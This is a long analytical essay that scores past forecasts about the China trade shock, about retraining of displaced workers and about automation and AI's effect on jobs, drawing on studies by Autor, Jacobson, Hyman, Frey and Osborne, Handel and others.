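### The forecasts about China

Forecasters failed to predict China's growth long before they misjudged its effects. In June 1989, shortly after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, *The Wall Street Journal* predicted that Zimbabwe would be among the leaders in growth over the next 25 years and China among the laggards. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 2.3% in 1991 to 18.8% in 2013.

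Official forecasts of the effect of China's WTO membership focused on tariffs. The US International Trade Commission estimated in 1999 that the tariff cuts China had offered would raise American imports from China by about 7% and exports to China by about 10%. President Clinton called the deal the economic equivalent of "a one-way street", because China was opening its market while the United States only kept its existing policy. American tariffs on most Chinese goods were already low, but annual imports from China grew by $304 billion (in 2007 prices) between 1991 and 2007.

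The Commission had estimated only the effect of tariff cuts, so this growth doesn't prove its model wrong. But the model left out much of what changed, including the rapid rise in Chinese factories' productivity and the end, with China's WTO membership, of the yearly vote in which Congress could have imposed much higher tariffs. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that American employment fell most after 2001 in the industries where the potential tariff increase had been largest.

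In 2000, Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute forecast that a growing trade deficit with China would eliminate more than 800,000 American jobs by 2010. He used the kind of multiplier that had failed to predict NAFTA's effect on jobs.

### Why economists expected regions to recover

Few economists published forecasts for particular towns, because most thought none were needed. According to Autor and colleagues, the consensus around 2000 was that trade had contributed little to the decline of factory work or to wage inequality, and that workers who lost their jobs to imports could easily move to other regions. Most economists also expected any remaining harm to fall on low-skilled workers everywhere, so that a furniture worker in North Carolina would suffer no more than a similarly skilled worker in Houston.

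This summary comes from the people who did most to overturn the consensus, so it might be exaggerated. But Edward Glaeser, a Harvard economist who had shared the consensus, gives a similar account in *Comments and Discussion* (2021). He writes that regional economists relied heavily on a 1992 study by Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz, which followed American states after they lost jobs. In a typical state, unemployment returned to normal after five to seven years, and wages after about a decade.

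Blanchard and Katz found that unemployment fell in a state that lost jobs because people left. The jobs did not come back, and the state remained permanently smaller than it would have been. The workers recovered by moving, so economists who cited the study as proof that regions bounce back were using it loosely.

Experts had good reasons to trust the pattern. More than 6% of Americans moved to another county every year between 1950 and 1992. The surge of Japanese imports from 1975 to 1985 had no visible effect on employment rates in the areas it hit, although a later study found that Black workers there lost jobs while white workers gained them. But those areas were richer and better educated than the ones that would later compete with China, so they were a poor guide to how the later areas would fare.

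Some evidence of slow adjustment was also available before China joined the WTO. John Bound and Harry Holzer reported in 2000 that less-educated workers were unlikely to leave declining places. Glaeser and a co-author had found that high unemployment in a city could last for thirty years. Glaeser recalls that such findings "seemed irrelevant" for larger American regions, which had always appeared to reinvent themselves.

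### How to measure the China shock

Economists call the surge of Chinese exports after 1991 the China shock. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated its effects by comparing 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Each zone's exposure depends on what it made before the surge:

$$\Delta IP_i = 100 \times \sum_j s_{ij}\,\Delta IP_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the share of zone $i$'s jobs that were in industry $j$, and $\Delta IP_j$ is the growth of Chinese imports in that industry relative to the size of the industry's American market. If 10% of a zone's jobs are in furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20% of the market, furniture adds 2 points to the zone's exposure. If another zone has 20% of its jobs in heavy machinery, where imports grow by only 1% of the market, machinery adds 0.2 points.

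A simple comparison of the two zones could mislead. If Americans suddenly want more furniture, imports and local furniture jobs may both rise, which would hide any jobs lost to imports. If American furniture makers fail for unrelated reasons, imports may rise to replace their output, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the lost jobs to China. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the part of import growth they could predict from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Changes inside American industry should have little effect on how much furniture Australians buy from China. Across industries, import growth in the eight countries was closely correlated (0.92) with import growth in the United States.

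The method would fail if demand for the same goods rose in all rich countries at once. To check, Autor and colleagues used a second method that removes the effect of demand in the buying country, and got similar results.

The 2016 review reports the effect of an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, roughly the difference over a decade between a heavily exposed zone and a lightly exposed one. For every 1,000 working-age adults, 6 fewer worked in manufacturing and about 2 fewer in other jobs, although the second figure is within the margin of error. Two more were unemployed and 5 or 6 more had left the labor force, so the unemployment rate reflected less than a third of the loss. Annual wage income fell by about $550 per adult, while government payments rose by only $58 per person.

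### How many jobs did the country lose?

Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, including Autor, Dorn and Hanson, turned these comparisons into national estimates for 1999 to 2011. They estimated that direct competition from China eliminated 560,000 manufacturing jobs, about a tenth of the 5.8 million that disappeared. Including job losses at the affected factories' suppliers raised the estimate to 985,000 in manufacturing and 2.0 million in the whole economy. A separate estimate of 2.4 million also accounted for lower spending by people in the affected areas and any new local jobs.

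The main objection is that comparing regions cannot produce a national total. Suppose trade with China cuts employment by 3% in exposed zones and raises it by 1% everywhere else, perhaps because cheaper goods leave people with more to spend. The comparison shows a gap of 4 percentage points, but whether the country gained or lost jobs depends on how many people live in each kind of zone. The gap would be the same if trade had cut employment by 5% in exposed zones and 1% elsewhere. Autor and colleagues accept this and treat their regional results as relative effects.

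In 2019, Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu raised a second objection, that the estimates left out exports. They counted the jobs created by growing American exports to the whole world and found that by 2011 these roughly matched or slightly exceeded the jobs lost to Chinese imports. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson reply that the study found no effect on manufacturing employment from exports to China itself. Between 2000 and 2012, American manufacturing imports from China grew about four times as much as exports to China. So the offsetting jobs came mostly from trade with other countries, and many might have existed even if China had stayed out of the WTO.

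Given the two objections, the claim that trade as a whole did not reduce total American employment is still defensible. The objections also mean that Scott's forecast cannot be scored as a national total, although it was close to the later estimate for manufacturing. They do not support the promise that opening trade with China in particular would create jobs through exports. Nor do they support the claims about regions and workers, because a claim that exposed places will not fall behind others is about relative effects, which the comparison measures.

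Other countries' experience suggests that heavy losses were avoidable. In Germany, jobs in firms that exported to China roughly offset those lost to Chinese imports. In Spain, other local employers hired many of the displaced factory workers, but in Norway unemployment rose instead.

### Recovery by 2019

A slow recovery is hard to distinguish from a shock that is still growing. By 2021, Autor and colleagues could tell them apart because Chinese competition had levelled off around 2010. China supplied 23.4% of American manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018.

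The losses lasted through 2019. By then, the shock had lowered the share of working-age adults in manufacturing by about 1.6 percentage points in a zone with average exposure, out of a national fall of 2.7 points. Jobs elsewhere in the local economy offset almost none of this loss. The share of adults with any job was also about 1.6 points lower, though the uncertainty range is roughly 0.3 to 2.8 points. The gap in total employment was widest in 2017 and had closed by only 9% when the data ended in 2019. On this measure, the adjustment time was more than nine years.

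Glaeser doubted that the recovery period should be counted from 2010. China's share of world manufacturing exports kept rising until 2015, and he suggested that firms driven out of one industry may have moved into another just before Chinese competitors arrived there too. If so, exposed regions had only four or five years to recover by 2019. But about 80% of the import growth that Autor and colleagues measured between 2000 and 2012 had happened by 2007. A late end to the shock could explain part of the delay, but probably not the almost complete lack of recovery.

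Few people moved away from the exposed areas, where the population fell only among immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39. Federal aid for workers displaced by trade had a "vanishingly small" effect on average incomes there, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021).

Places with many college graduates lost factory jobs at about the same rate as others, but they eventually gained more jobs than they had lost. Nearly all the lasting damage occurred in less-educated places, so the old belief that regions are resilient was accurate for some of the country. The decline of coal, which began in 1980, also did lasting damage, and employment rates in coal regions were still low more than 25 years later.

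### Did places or people recover?

Autor and colleagues' 2025 study used records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. They found that after 2010, exposed areas more than regained the jobs they had lost. This seems to contradict the earlier study, which found no recovery in the share of adults with a job.

The number of jobs in a zone can recover fully while the share of adults with a job falls, if the population grows. For example, a zone with 100,000 working-age adults and 70,000 jobs might lose 5,000 factory jobs and gain 6,000 jobs in shops, schools and clinics, leaving it with 71,000. If the number of adults meanwhile grew to 104,000, the share with a job would fall from 70% to 68.3%.

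Something similar happened in the exposed zones, where the population shrank less or grew more than elsewhere. This conflicts with the modest population losses in the 2021 paper, possibly because the two studies used different data. Both found that displaced workers did not move away in large numbers. In the later study, people who worked in manufacturing in the exposed zones when the shock began were less likely than similar people elsewhere to end up working in another zone.

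Most of the new jobs went to people other than the former factory workers. These people were disproportionately women, college graduates, members of minorities and immigrants, and many were young people in their first job. The work was mostly in services that tend to pay poorly, such as restaurants, shops and local health care. The former factory workers were more likely to stop working or to take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing. Those without a degree and those who had already earned little did worst. In a summary of the research, Autor and colleagues write that these workers mostly do not leave the labor force but "age in place" without fully recovering their earnings.

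The result is almost the reverse of what Blanchard and Katz found. In the states they studied, workers left and unemployment returned to normal, but the lost jobs never came back. After the China shock, the jobs came back, but the workers stayed where they were and the employment rate remained low. A forecast that "regions will recover within a decade" is right about the number of jobs but wrong about the employment rate. It is also wrong about the people who had the old jobs, whom it was usually meant to reassure.

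### The economists who changed their minds

Glaeser includes himself among the economists who were "almost unalloyed boosters of free trade" and who rarely imagined that NAFTA or China's entry to the WTO could do such lasting damage to whole regions. He writes that trade economists knew low-wage workers could be hurt by trade but seldom asked where those workers lived.

Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on trade, similarly admitted in 2019 that he and others had studied how trade affected broad groups, such as workers without a degree, and had paid too little attention to particular industries and towns. He wrote that they had also failed to foresee how fast imports would grow. A textbook he wrote with Maurice Obstfeld did warn that trade tends to make low-skilled American workers worse off "not just temporarily, but on a sustained basis".

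The two admissions concern who lost from trade and for how long. Neither contradicts the claim that trade raised national income. Autor and colleagues also accept that claim, but they consider the gain from trade with China small. They calculate that average real incomes fell in a substantial number of zones, even with generous estimates of how much consumers saved on cheaper goods.

Most of these mistakes would not appear in a list of failed forecasts, because nobody had written them down as forecasts. Economists published estimates of national output, average wages and the trade balance, but simply assumed that migration would allow towns exposed to trade to recover. A reader who checked the profession's record on national totals in 2000 would have found it good, but would have learned very little about Hickory, North Carolina, a furniture-making center.

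### Scorecard

| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade surplus with Mexico of $7 billion to $9 billion by 1995 | Hufbauer and Schott, 1993 | Technology (here, trade) | Reassuring | Deficit of $15.8 billion | Wrong |
| About 170,000 net new US jobs by 1995 | Hufbauer and Schott, 1993 | Total employment | Reassuring | Little effect on total employment | Wrong |
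| 200,000 new US jobs in two years, a million in five | Clinton, 1993 | Total employment | Reassuring | Little effect on total employment | Wrong |
| US trade deficit with Mexico of $13.5 billion to $30 billion by 1999 | Prestowitz and colleagues, by 1993 | Technology (here, trade) | Alarming | Deficit of $22.8 billion | Right |
| NAFTA costs 400,000 to 900,000 US jobs | Prestowitz and colleagues, by 1993 | Total employment | Alarming | Little effect on total employment | Wrong |
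| NAFTA costs up to 5.9 million US jobs | Perot and Choate, 1993 | Total employment | Alarming | Slightly more factory jobs in 2000 than in 1993 | Wrong |
| NAFTA has very small effects on US output and average wages | Most studies reviewed by Arnold, 1993 | Total (output and wages) | Reassuring | Small effects | Right |
| Workers in shrinking industries suffer only temporarily | Arnold, 1993 | Speed | Reassuring | Much slower wage growth for exposed high-school dropouts to 2000, but no length to compare | Cannot be scored |
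| China's growth lags until 2014 | *The Wall Street Journal*, 1989 | Technology (here, trade) | Reassuring for competitors | Share of world manufacturing exports up from 2.3% to 18.8% | Wrong |
| Deficit with China costs over 800,000 US jobs by 2010 | Scott, 2000 | Total employment | Alarming | About 985,000 manufacturing jobs lost by 2011; net national total disputed | Right for manufacturing, cannot be scored as a total |
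| Workers displaced by trade readily move to other regions | Consensus of about 2000 | Speed | Reassuring | Little migration by 2019 | Wrong |
| Regions recover within about a decade | Economists citing Blanchard and Katz | Speed | Reassuring | Exposed places regained jobs by 2019, but not their employment rates | Right for the number of jobs, wrong for employment rates |
| Low-skilled workers everywhere share the losses | Consensus of about 2000 | Distribution | Reassuring | Losses concentrated in exposed places and among exposed workers | Wrong |

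## Scoring the promise that displaced workers would retrain and recover

Around 2000, economists expected that workers who lost their jobs to imports would move away, but few did. Politicians more often promise that displaced workers will learn a new trade, and the RAND panel of 1964 considered retraining the most likely of its ten countermeasures. The promise combines two forecasts: that most displaced workers will get training, and that training will restore their earnings. The better workers recover without training, the less it has to achieve.

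### Earnings after a mass layoff

The best-known estimate comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used employers' tax reports to follow 6,435 people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left it between 1980 and 1986. Their firms had all shed at least 30% of their jobs, so few of the workers had chosen to leave.

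In the first year, these workers earned less than expected by about 40% of their 1979 pay. In the fifth year the gap was still about 25%, and it had barely narrowed since the third. By the fifth year they had made up only about a third of the first-year loss, so their adjustment time was longer than five years, and they may never have recovered half of it.

The workers who left in late 1981 show how the calculation works. Amounts are average yearly earnings in 1987 dollars.

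| Year | Displaced in late 1981 | Kept their jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 average | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $24,748 | $9,079 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |

The loss in 1986 is how much the earnings gap between displaced workers and other workers had grown since the 1970s, about $5,200. Simply comparing the displaced workers' earnings in 1986 with those in 1981, the year they lost their jobs, would give a loss of only $500, because it ignores both the fall in their pay before they left and the raises that other workers got.

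Unemployment caused only a small part of displaced workers' losses. Jacobson and colleagues put the average loss up to retirement at about $80,000 in present value, and at most a quarter of that came from time out of work. The rest came from lower pay in later jobs. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found the same pattern in Washington State after the Great Recession. Hourly wages dropped when workers lost their jobs and recovered slowly. Only 17% of the loss came from leaving employers that paid above the going rate.

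Losses varied widely by industry, place and year. After five years, the earnings of workers from steel and other primary metals were down 40%, and those of workers from finance, insurance and real estate only 3.5%. The loss was 34% for people who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, when work was scarce, and 19% in Philadelphia in 1985, when it was plentiful. Factory workers who found another factory job lost 17% to 19%, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%. This casts some doubt on retraining, which often aims to move people out of a declining sector, though the workers who left may have been the ones no factory would hire.

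Jacobson and colleagues' 25% figure excludes the quarter of senior leavers who never again had recorded earnings in Pennsylvania. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the loss by about 15 percentage points, but some had moved away or become self-employed. Workers with this much seniority made up only about 18% of displaced Americans, so the typical loss was probably smaller.

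### The gradual decline of an occupation

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to everyone in a shrinking occupation, including those who never lose a job. They compared two editions of the Occupational Outlook Handbook, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes hundreds of occupations, to find those whose American employment had fallen by more than 25% since the mid-1980s, such as typists and telephone operators. They then matched these occupations to Swedish records.

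The 1986 edition also contained the Bureau's forecast for each occupation. Edin and colleagues compared workers in occupations with similar forecasts, so they could focus on declines that few people had expected. The Bureau often missed turning points, as it did for bank tellers, and those misses gave the researchers unexpected declines to study.

One study followed Swedes who were 25 to 36 in 1985. Between 1986 and 2013, those who had started in a declining occupation earned 5% less in total than people of similar age, education and earlier pay. They earned 2% less than people who also did similar work in similar industries. Many of the workers who started in declining occupations had moved to other ones. Those who had started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost more, between 8% and 11%.

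The two studies use different scales, so their results can be compared only roughly. The Swedish loss equals between 1 and 2.2 years of a worker's starting pay. Jacobson and colleagues thought that Pennsylvanians with 28 years left before retirement would likely keep losing $6,000 a year. If they did, they would lose nearly seven years of their 1979 pay, at least three times the Swedish loss.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the jobs disappear. An occupation can shrink for decades through retirement and reduced hiring, so many of its workers never lose a job. If one worker in five lost 25% of their earnings and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be 5%. A mass layoff, by contrast, puts many people with the same skills on the local job market at once.

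The comparison groups also differ. Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who kept the same employer throughout, an unusually secure group, which makes the loss look larger. The Swedish comparison group included people who lost jobs for other reasons. Sweden also spends heavily on helping the unemployed, and there is some evidence that its retraining programs raise earnings. But Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though with less certainty, so the difference between countries is unlikely to be the main explanation.

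A forecaster who expects an occupation to shrink slowly can therefore cite the Swedish result as reassurance. But the result offers little evidence about people who suddenly lose a long-held job, the group to whom politicians usually promise retraining.

### The Manpower Act of 1962

Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act to retrain people who had lost their jobs to automation. When President Kennedy signed the act, he promised that it would make possible "the training of the hundreds of thousands of workers who are denied employment" for lack of skills (Mullin 2022, *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*). Many supporters believed that employers had vacancies they could not fill and that retrained workers could take them, according to *MDTA*, Kremen's history of the act for the Department of Labor.

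There were early reasons to doubt that displaced workers would retrain and recover. The US Employment Service had found that many industries would rather train young workers in new processes than retrain their older ones. Congress also dropped a plan to pay the moving costs of workers who lived far from the vacancies, though it extended living allowances from 52 weeks to 104.

The program soon shifted from displaced workers to other people. LaLonde (2003), in *Employment and Training Programs*, reports that by fiscal year 1966 only a third of the men in classroom courses had ten or more years of work experience, and only 19% were claiming unemployment insurance. With unemployment below 4%, Congress then redirected the program toward the poor.

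Early evaluations reported favorable results, but their methods were weak. The New York State Department of Labor surveyed 825 graduates and reported that 80% had jobs and that 69% earned at least 50 cents an hour more than before. But only 569 people replied, so the true employment rate could have been anywhere from 55% to 86%, depending on how many of the others had jobs. The survey also left out people who had dropped out of their courses, and it had no comparison group. Main (1966), a national evaluation for the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center, used a comparison group, but it was only roughly matched to the trainees.

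Since nobody ran a randomized trial, the act's effect on workers displaced by automation remains unknown.

### Trade adjustment assistance

Congress created trade adjustment assistance in 1962 and rebuilt it in 1974. The program pays for training and extends unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs to imports or offshoring. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists three goals, of which only the first, easing workers' transition, amounts to a forecast about recovery. The other two are to compensate workers and to relieve political pressure for protectionism.

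Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared participants with similar unemployed people outside the program and found little benefit after four years. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, points out that the timing was unlucky. The workers lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and many finished two or three years of training during a deep recession. The comparison group looked for work earlier, when jobs were easier to find.

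Hyman used a better method. The Department of Labor assigns each group of applicants to an investigator, and some investigators approve more applications than others. Similar groups of workers can therefore have different chances of getting help, almost as if by lottery. Hyman used these differences to study about 300,000 workers.

Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of that gain came from higher wages. But the yearly gain had shrunk to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman suspects that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

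This is the most favorable evidence that retraining helps displaced workers, but the gain is still well short of a full recovery. A gain of $50,000 over ten years averages $5,000 a year, whereas the long-term loss in Pennsylvania was roughly $12,000 a year in 2010s prices. The return on the program's cost was between zero and 9.1% a year, which Hyman considers a low estimate because not everyone who qualified took the training.

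Low take-up is a separate problem. National Skills Coalition's *How the losers in America's trade policies got left behind* describes a closed Owens-Illinois plant in Clarion, Pennsylvania, where every worker qualified for the program. Six years later, about 35 had gone back to college or completed vocational school.

### Randomized trials of federal training

The randomized trial that came closest to testing the promise took place in New Jersey in the 1980s. It covered people over 25 who were claiming unemployment insurance and had held their last job for at least three years. Some had to attend a two-week job search workshop, and a randomly chosen part of that group was also referred to training. Because the choice was random, those referred and the rest of the workshop group should have differed only by chance at the start.

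Jacobson and colleagues report that job search help raised earnings by $450 over a year and cost a few hundred dollars a person. Adding a referral to training produced no significant further gain, although training cost at least $2,300. Some people who were referred probably didn't complete a course, so the trial tested the offer of training more than training itself. The $450 gain from job search help was less than a tenth of the $6,000 a year that senior workers were losing.

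A much larger trial tested the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal training program of the 1980s and 1990s. It followed more than 20,000 adults and out-of-school young people at 16 sites for 30 months, according to the Heritage Foundation, which is critical of federal training. Most of the program's participants were poor, and few had lost a long-held job. LaLonde reviewed the whole literature and concluded that federal programs had consistently helped disadvantaged adults find work, but that the findings for displaced workers were "unclear". According to Mullin, a later review by Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith found that programs under the 1998 Workforce Investment Act raised earnings for adults in general but appeared to be "worse than useless" for displaced workers.

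LaLonde's explanation for the small effects is that the government spent so little. Jacobson and colleagues calculated what success would have cost. If training earned a return of 12% a year, which is high for education, making up a loss of $6,000 a year would take

$$\frac{6{,}000}{0.12} = 50{,}000$$

dollars per worker, enough for two years of full-time study including lost wages. Typical programs cost a few thousand dollars. About 350,000 senior workers lost their jobs each year in the early 1980s, so the bill would have been $17.5 billion a year, or about $38 billion in 2017 prices. In 2017 the federal government committed $13.9 billion to all its employment and training programs combined.

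The United States never tried retraining on the scale the promise required. That would be a fair defense for a forecaster who said "if we pay for two years of college", but not for one who simply said that displaced workers would retrain, because that forecast had to account for low funding.

### Programs aimed at one sector

Newer programs promise people a better-paid job in a single industry with many vacancies, such as health care or information technology, and train them for it, often with advice from local employers. In 2020, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of several such programs and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training, far more than in most federal programs.

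This result may not apply to displaced workers. The programs served mainly low-wage workers and screened applicants for those the organizers thought likely to succeed. A 20% raise is a clear improvement for someone on low pay, but a 50-year-old machinist who lost a union wage and now earns 25% less needs a 33% raise just to get back to the old level. The programs were also small, and they might not work as well with many more trainees competing for the same vacancies.

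### How evaluations mislead

People usually enter training at a low point, shortly after losing a job, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. The Pennsylvanians who lost their jobs in late 1981 earned 26% more in 1986 than in 1982, but they were still $5,200 a year short. If they had all taken a course in 1982, its organizers could have advertised a 26% raise.

Comparing trainees with other unemployed people can still misstate the effect of training, because those who volunteer may be more determined or may have worse prospects. Ashenfelter and Card estimated that the program that replaced the Manpower Act raised men's earnings by about $300 a year, but only under one assumption about why the men had enrolled. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), LaLonde checked such methods against a randomized trial and found that many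 failed to reproduce its result.

Trials can err in the other direction, understating the gain from training when members of the comparison group also train. Mullin quotes Smith's story of a community college class that included a member of a trial's training group and a member of its comparison group. If 60% of the training group and 30% of the comparison group train, a real gain of $1,000 per trainee appears as a difference of only $300 between the groups.

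The length of the follow-up matters as much. The first results from a trial of the Workforce Investment Act covered the first 15 months, when anyone on a two-year course would still have been studying. On Hyman's figures, trade adjustment assistance looks like a failure while people are training, a success several years later and a temporary boost after ten years. A 30-month trial is too short to show whether a gain lasts.

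Finally, even an accurate estimate of the effect on trainees doesn't cover the people who never enroll. In the early 1990s, the main federal program for displaced workers served about 120,000 people a year, while roughly two million had lost their jobs each year in the 1980s. Even if every participant's earnings had recovered, a program of that size would have helped only about 6% of them. Many participants also receive no training. Barnow and Smith cite a 2002 to 2005 count showing that fewer than half of the adults leaving the federal program had received classroom training.

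Skeptics of retraining can also overstate their case. Thierer (2023) writes in *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?* that retraining programs "typically fail to produce much of value for workers or society." That is close to true for displaced workers in short federal courses, but not for disadvantaged adults or the best sector programs.

### Scorecard

| Claim | Author, year | Claim type | Direction | Outcome | Verdict |
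|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training will get workers displaced by automation back into jobs | Kennedy and supporters of the Manpower Act, 1962 | Remedy | Reassuring | No sound comparison; program turned to the poor in 1966 | Cannot be scored |
| Trade adjustment assistance will ease displaced workers' transition | Congress, 1974 | Remedy | Reassuring | About $50,000 more over ten years, but no yearly gain by the tenth | Partly right |
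| Federal training will raise displaced workers' earnings | Supporters of federal programs, 1980s and 1990s | Remedy | Reassuring | No significant gain beyond job search help in New Jersey; poor results in later reviews | Wrong for short courses |
| Training for one sector leads to better-paid work | Supporters of sector programs, since about 2000 | Remedy | Reassuring | Earnings up 12% to 34% in trials | Right for screened low-wage applicants, untested for most displaced workers |
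| Most displaced workers will retrain and recover | Common political promise | Remedy and speed | Reassuring | Main program reached about 6% a year; senior workers still down 25% after five years | Wrong for senior workers after mass layoffs |
| Retraining programs produce little of value | Thierer, 2023 | Remedy | Alarming | Small gains for displaced workers, larger ones for some other groups | Partly right |

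## Scoring the forecasts about AI and jobs made since 2013

Researchers needed ten years of records to see that the gains from trade adjustment assistance faded, and many forecasts about AI and jobs are less than ten years old. A grader who scored them now could mistake a slow start for a failure, but waiting until all of them are due would mean learning nothing until the 2030s. Graders need a fifth verdict for these forecasts, "not yet due", with a note of how fast things would have to change for each forecast to come true.

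### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known figure in the debate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation.

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne began with 70 occupations. They and a group of machine learning researchers read the official description of each job and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled the occupation 1 if they thought it could, and 0 otherwise. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants were among the 37 that got a 1. Surgeons, lawyers and waiters got a 0.

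Next, they described 702 occupations using nine ratings from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The ratings covered three kinds of work that they thought machines did badly: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creative work, and dealing with people. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, worked out how the ratings differed between the two groups of labelled occupations. It then gave every occupation a score $f$, which converts into a probability of being automatable:

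$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 means a 50% probability of automation, and a score of about 0.85 means 70%. Frey and Osborne called a probability of 70% or more "high risk". Occupations at high risk accounted for 47% of American jobs in 2010, while 19% of jobs were at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) tested its classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the occupations that experts had labelled and testing it on the other half. The classifier ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled non-automatable about nine times in ten. This showed that it could reproduce the experts' opinions, but not whether those opinions were right.

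### What the 47% did and did not predict

In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs were in occupations resembling those a group of engineers considered fully automatable. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out wages, the cost of machines, regulation and the creation of new jobs. Many readers nevertheless took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The only timeframe Frey and Osborne gave was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

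Osborne and Frey went further in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), writing that their original study "wasn't even a prediction". That is too generous, because the study also described high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected most transport and logistics workers, and the bulk of office support workers, to be in the first wave of substitution.

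The 47% should therefore be scored as a claim about what machines will be able to do, not as a forecast of job losses, and its deadline is 2033 at the latest. Osborne and Frey defended its size by pointing out that farming employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. But most of that decline took about seventy years, which gave farm workers far longer to adapt than a decade or two.

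They also gave waiters as an example of the classifier beating the experts. The experts had labelled the job as not automatable, and the classifier disagreed. They wrote that Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, proved the classifier right in 2016. But Eatsa had closed most of its restaurants by the time they wrote this, and it closed the rest in 2019. The chain showed that a restaurant could run without waiters, but it didn't show that the practice would become common.

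Frey and Osborne's forecast about which workers would be affected is more specific than their 47% figure. They expected computers to replace mainly low-skilled and low-paid workers in the near future, and thought creative and social skills would protect other workers for a decade or two. They gave mathematics as an example of protected creative work. In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that settles one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Mathematicians still have jobs, so the forecast hasn't failed, but one of the obstacles to automation it relied on has weakened much faster than expected.

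### Two tests of the high-risk list

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, examined the method and the early results, and found some of the labels hard to believe. The experts had called accountants and auditors fully automatable, although the official task list includes interviewing staff and advising managers. They had also assumed that the necessary data would be available, even though collecting information is an important part of many jobs they labelled. The classifier also gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need manual dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as an obstacle.

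The headline number also depends heavily on the 70% cutoff for high risk. In Coelli and Borland's figures, which leave out the self-employed, 48% of workers are at high risk with that cutoff, compared with 64% at a 50% cutoff and 31% at a 90% cutoff.

Coelli and Borland then tested whether American occupations that Frey and Osborne had given higher probabilities of automation did worse than others between 2013 and 2018. They did not test whether 47% of jobs had vanished. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in other occupations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The exact probabilities predicted slow growth somewhat better than the high-risk label did. But they added almost no predictive power once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether an occupation consisted of routine office or sales work, which economists had considered vulnerable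 since 2003. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had rated as high risk, nearly doubled.

In 2022, Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of jobs in danger. For ten of them, such as truck drivers, translators and fast food workers, AI and robots were the main technological threat. Older computer technology had already affected the other 17, such as cashiers and telemarketers.

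| Occupations | Growth the Bureau projected, 2008–18 | Actual growth, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten threatened mainly by AI and robots | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| Seventeen already affected by older computers | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All occupations | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The occupations threatened by AI grew twice as fast as employment overall. Handel also calculated that to lose 47% of its jobs over twenty years, an occupation would have to shrink by more than a quarter every decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only about 15% of occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank that fast.

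Both tests are good evidence that writers in the 2010s were wrong about how soon jobs would disappear. They provide little evidence about later AI, because their employment data end about four years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Handel wrote that code-generating programs often failed or needed human correction, which limited their use. He reported a projection that the number of computer programmers would fall by 9% between 2019 and 2029. By 2024 the number had fallen by about 40%, although offshoring and changing job titles explain part of the drop.

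### Three forecasts with dates

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, polled nearly 300 experts in 2015 and 2016. On average, they expected world unemployment to be 11% in 2020, 16% in 2030 and 24% in 2050. The International Labour Organization's estimate for 2020 is between 6% and 7%, even though the pandemic closed workplaces around the world. The panel missed by more than 4 percentage points, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed by less than 1, so the panel's skill score is below −3.

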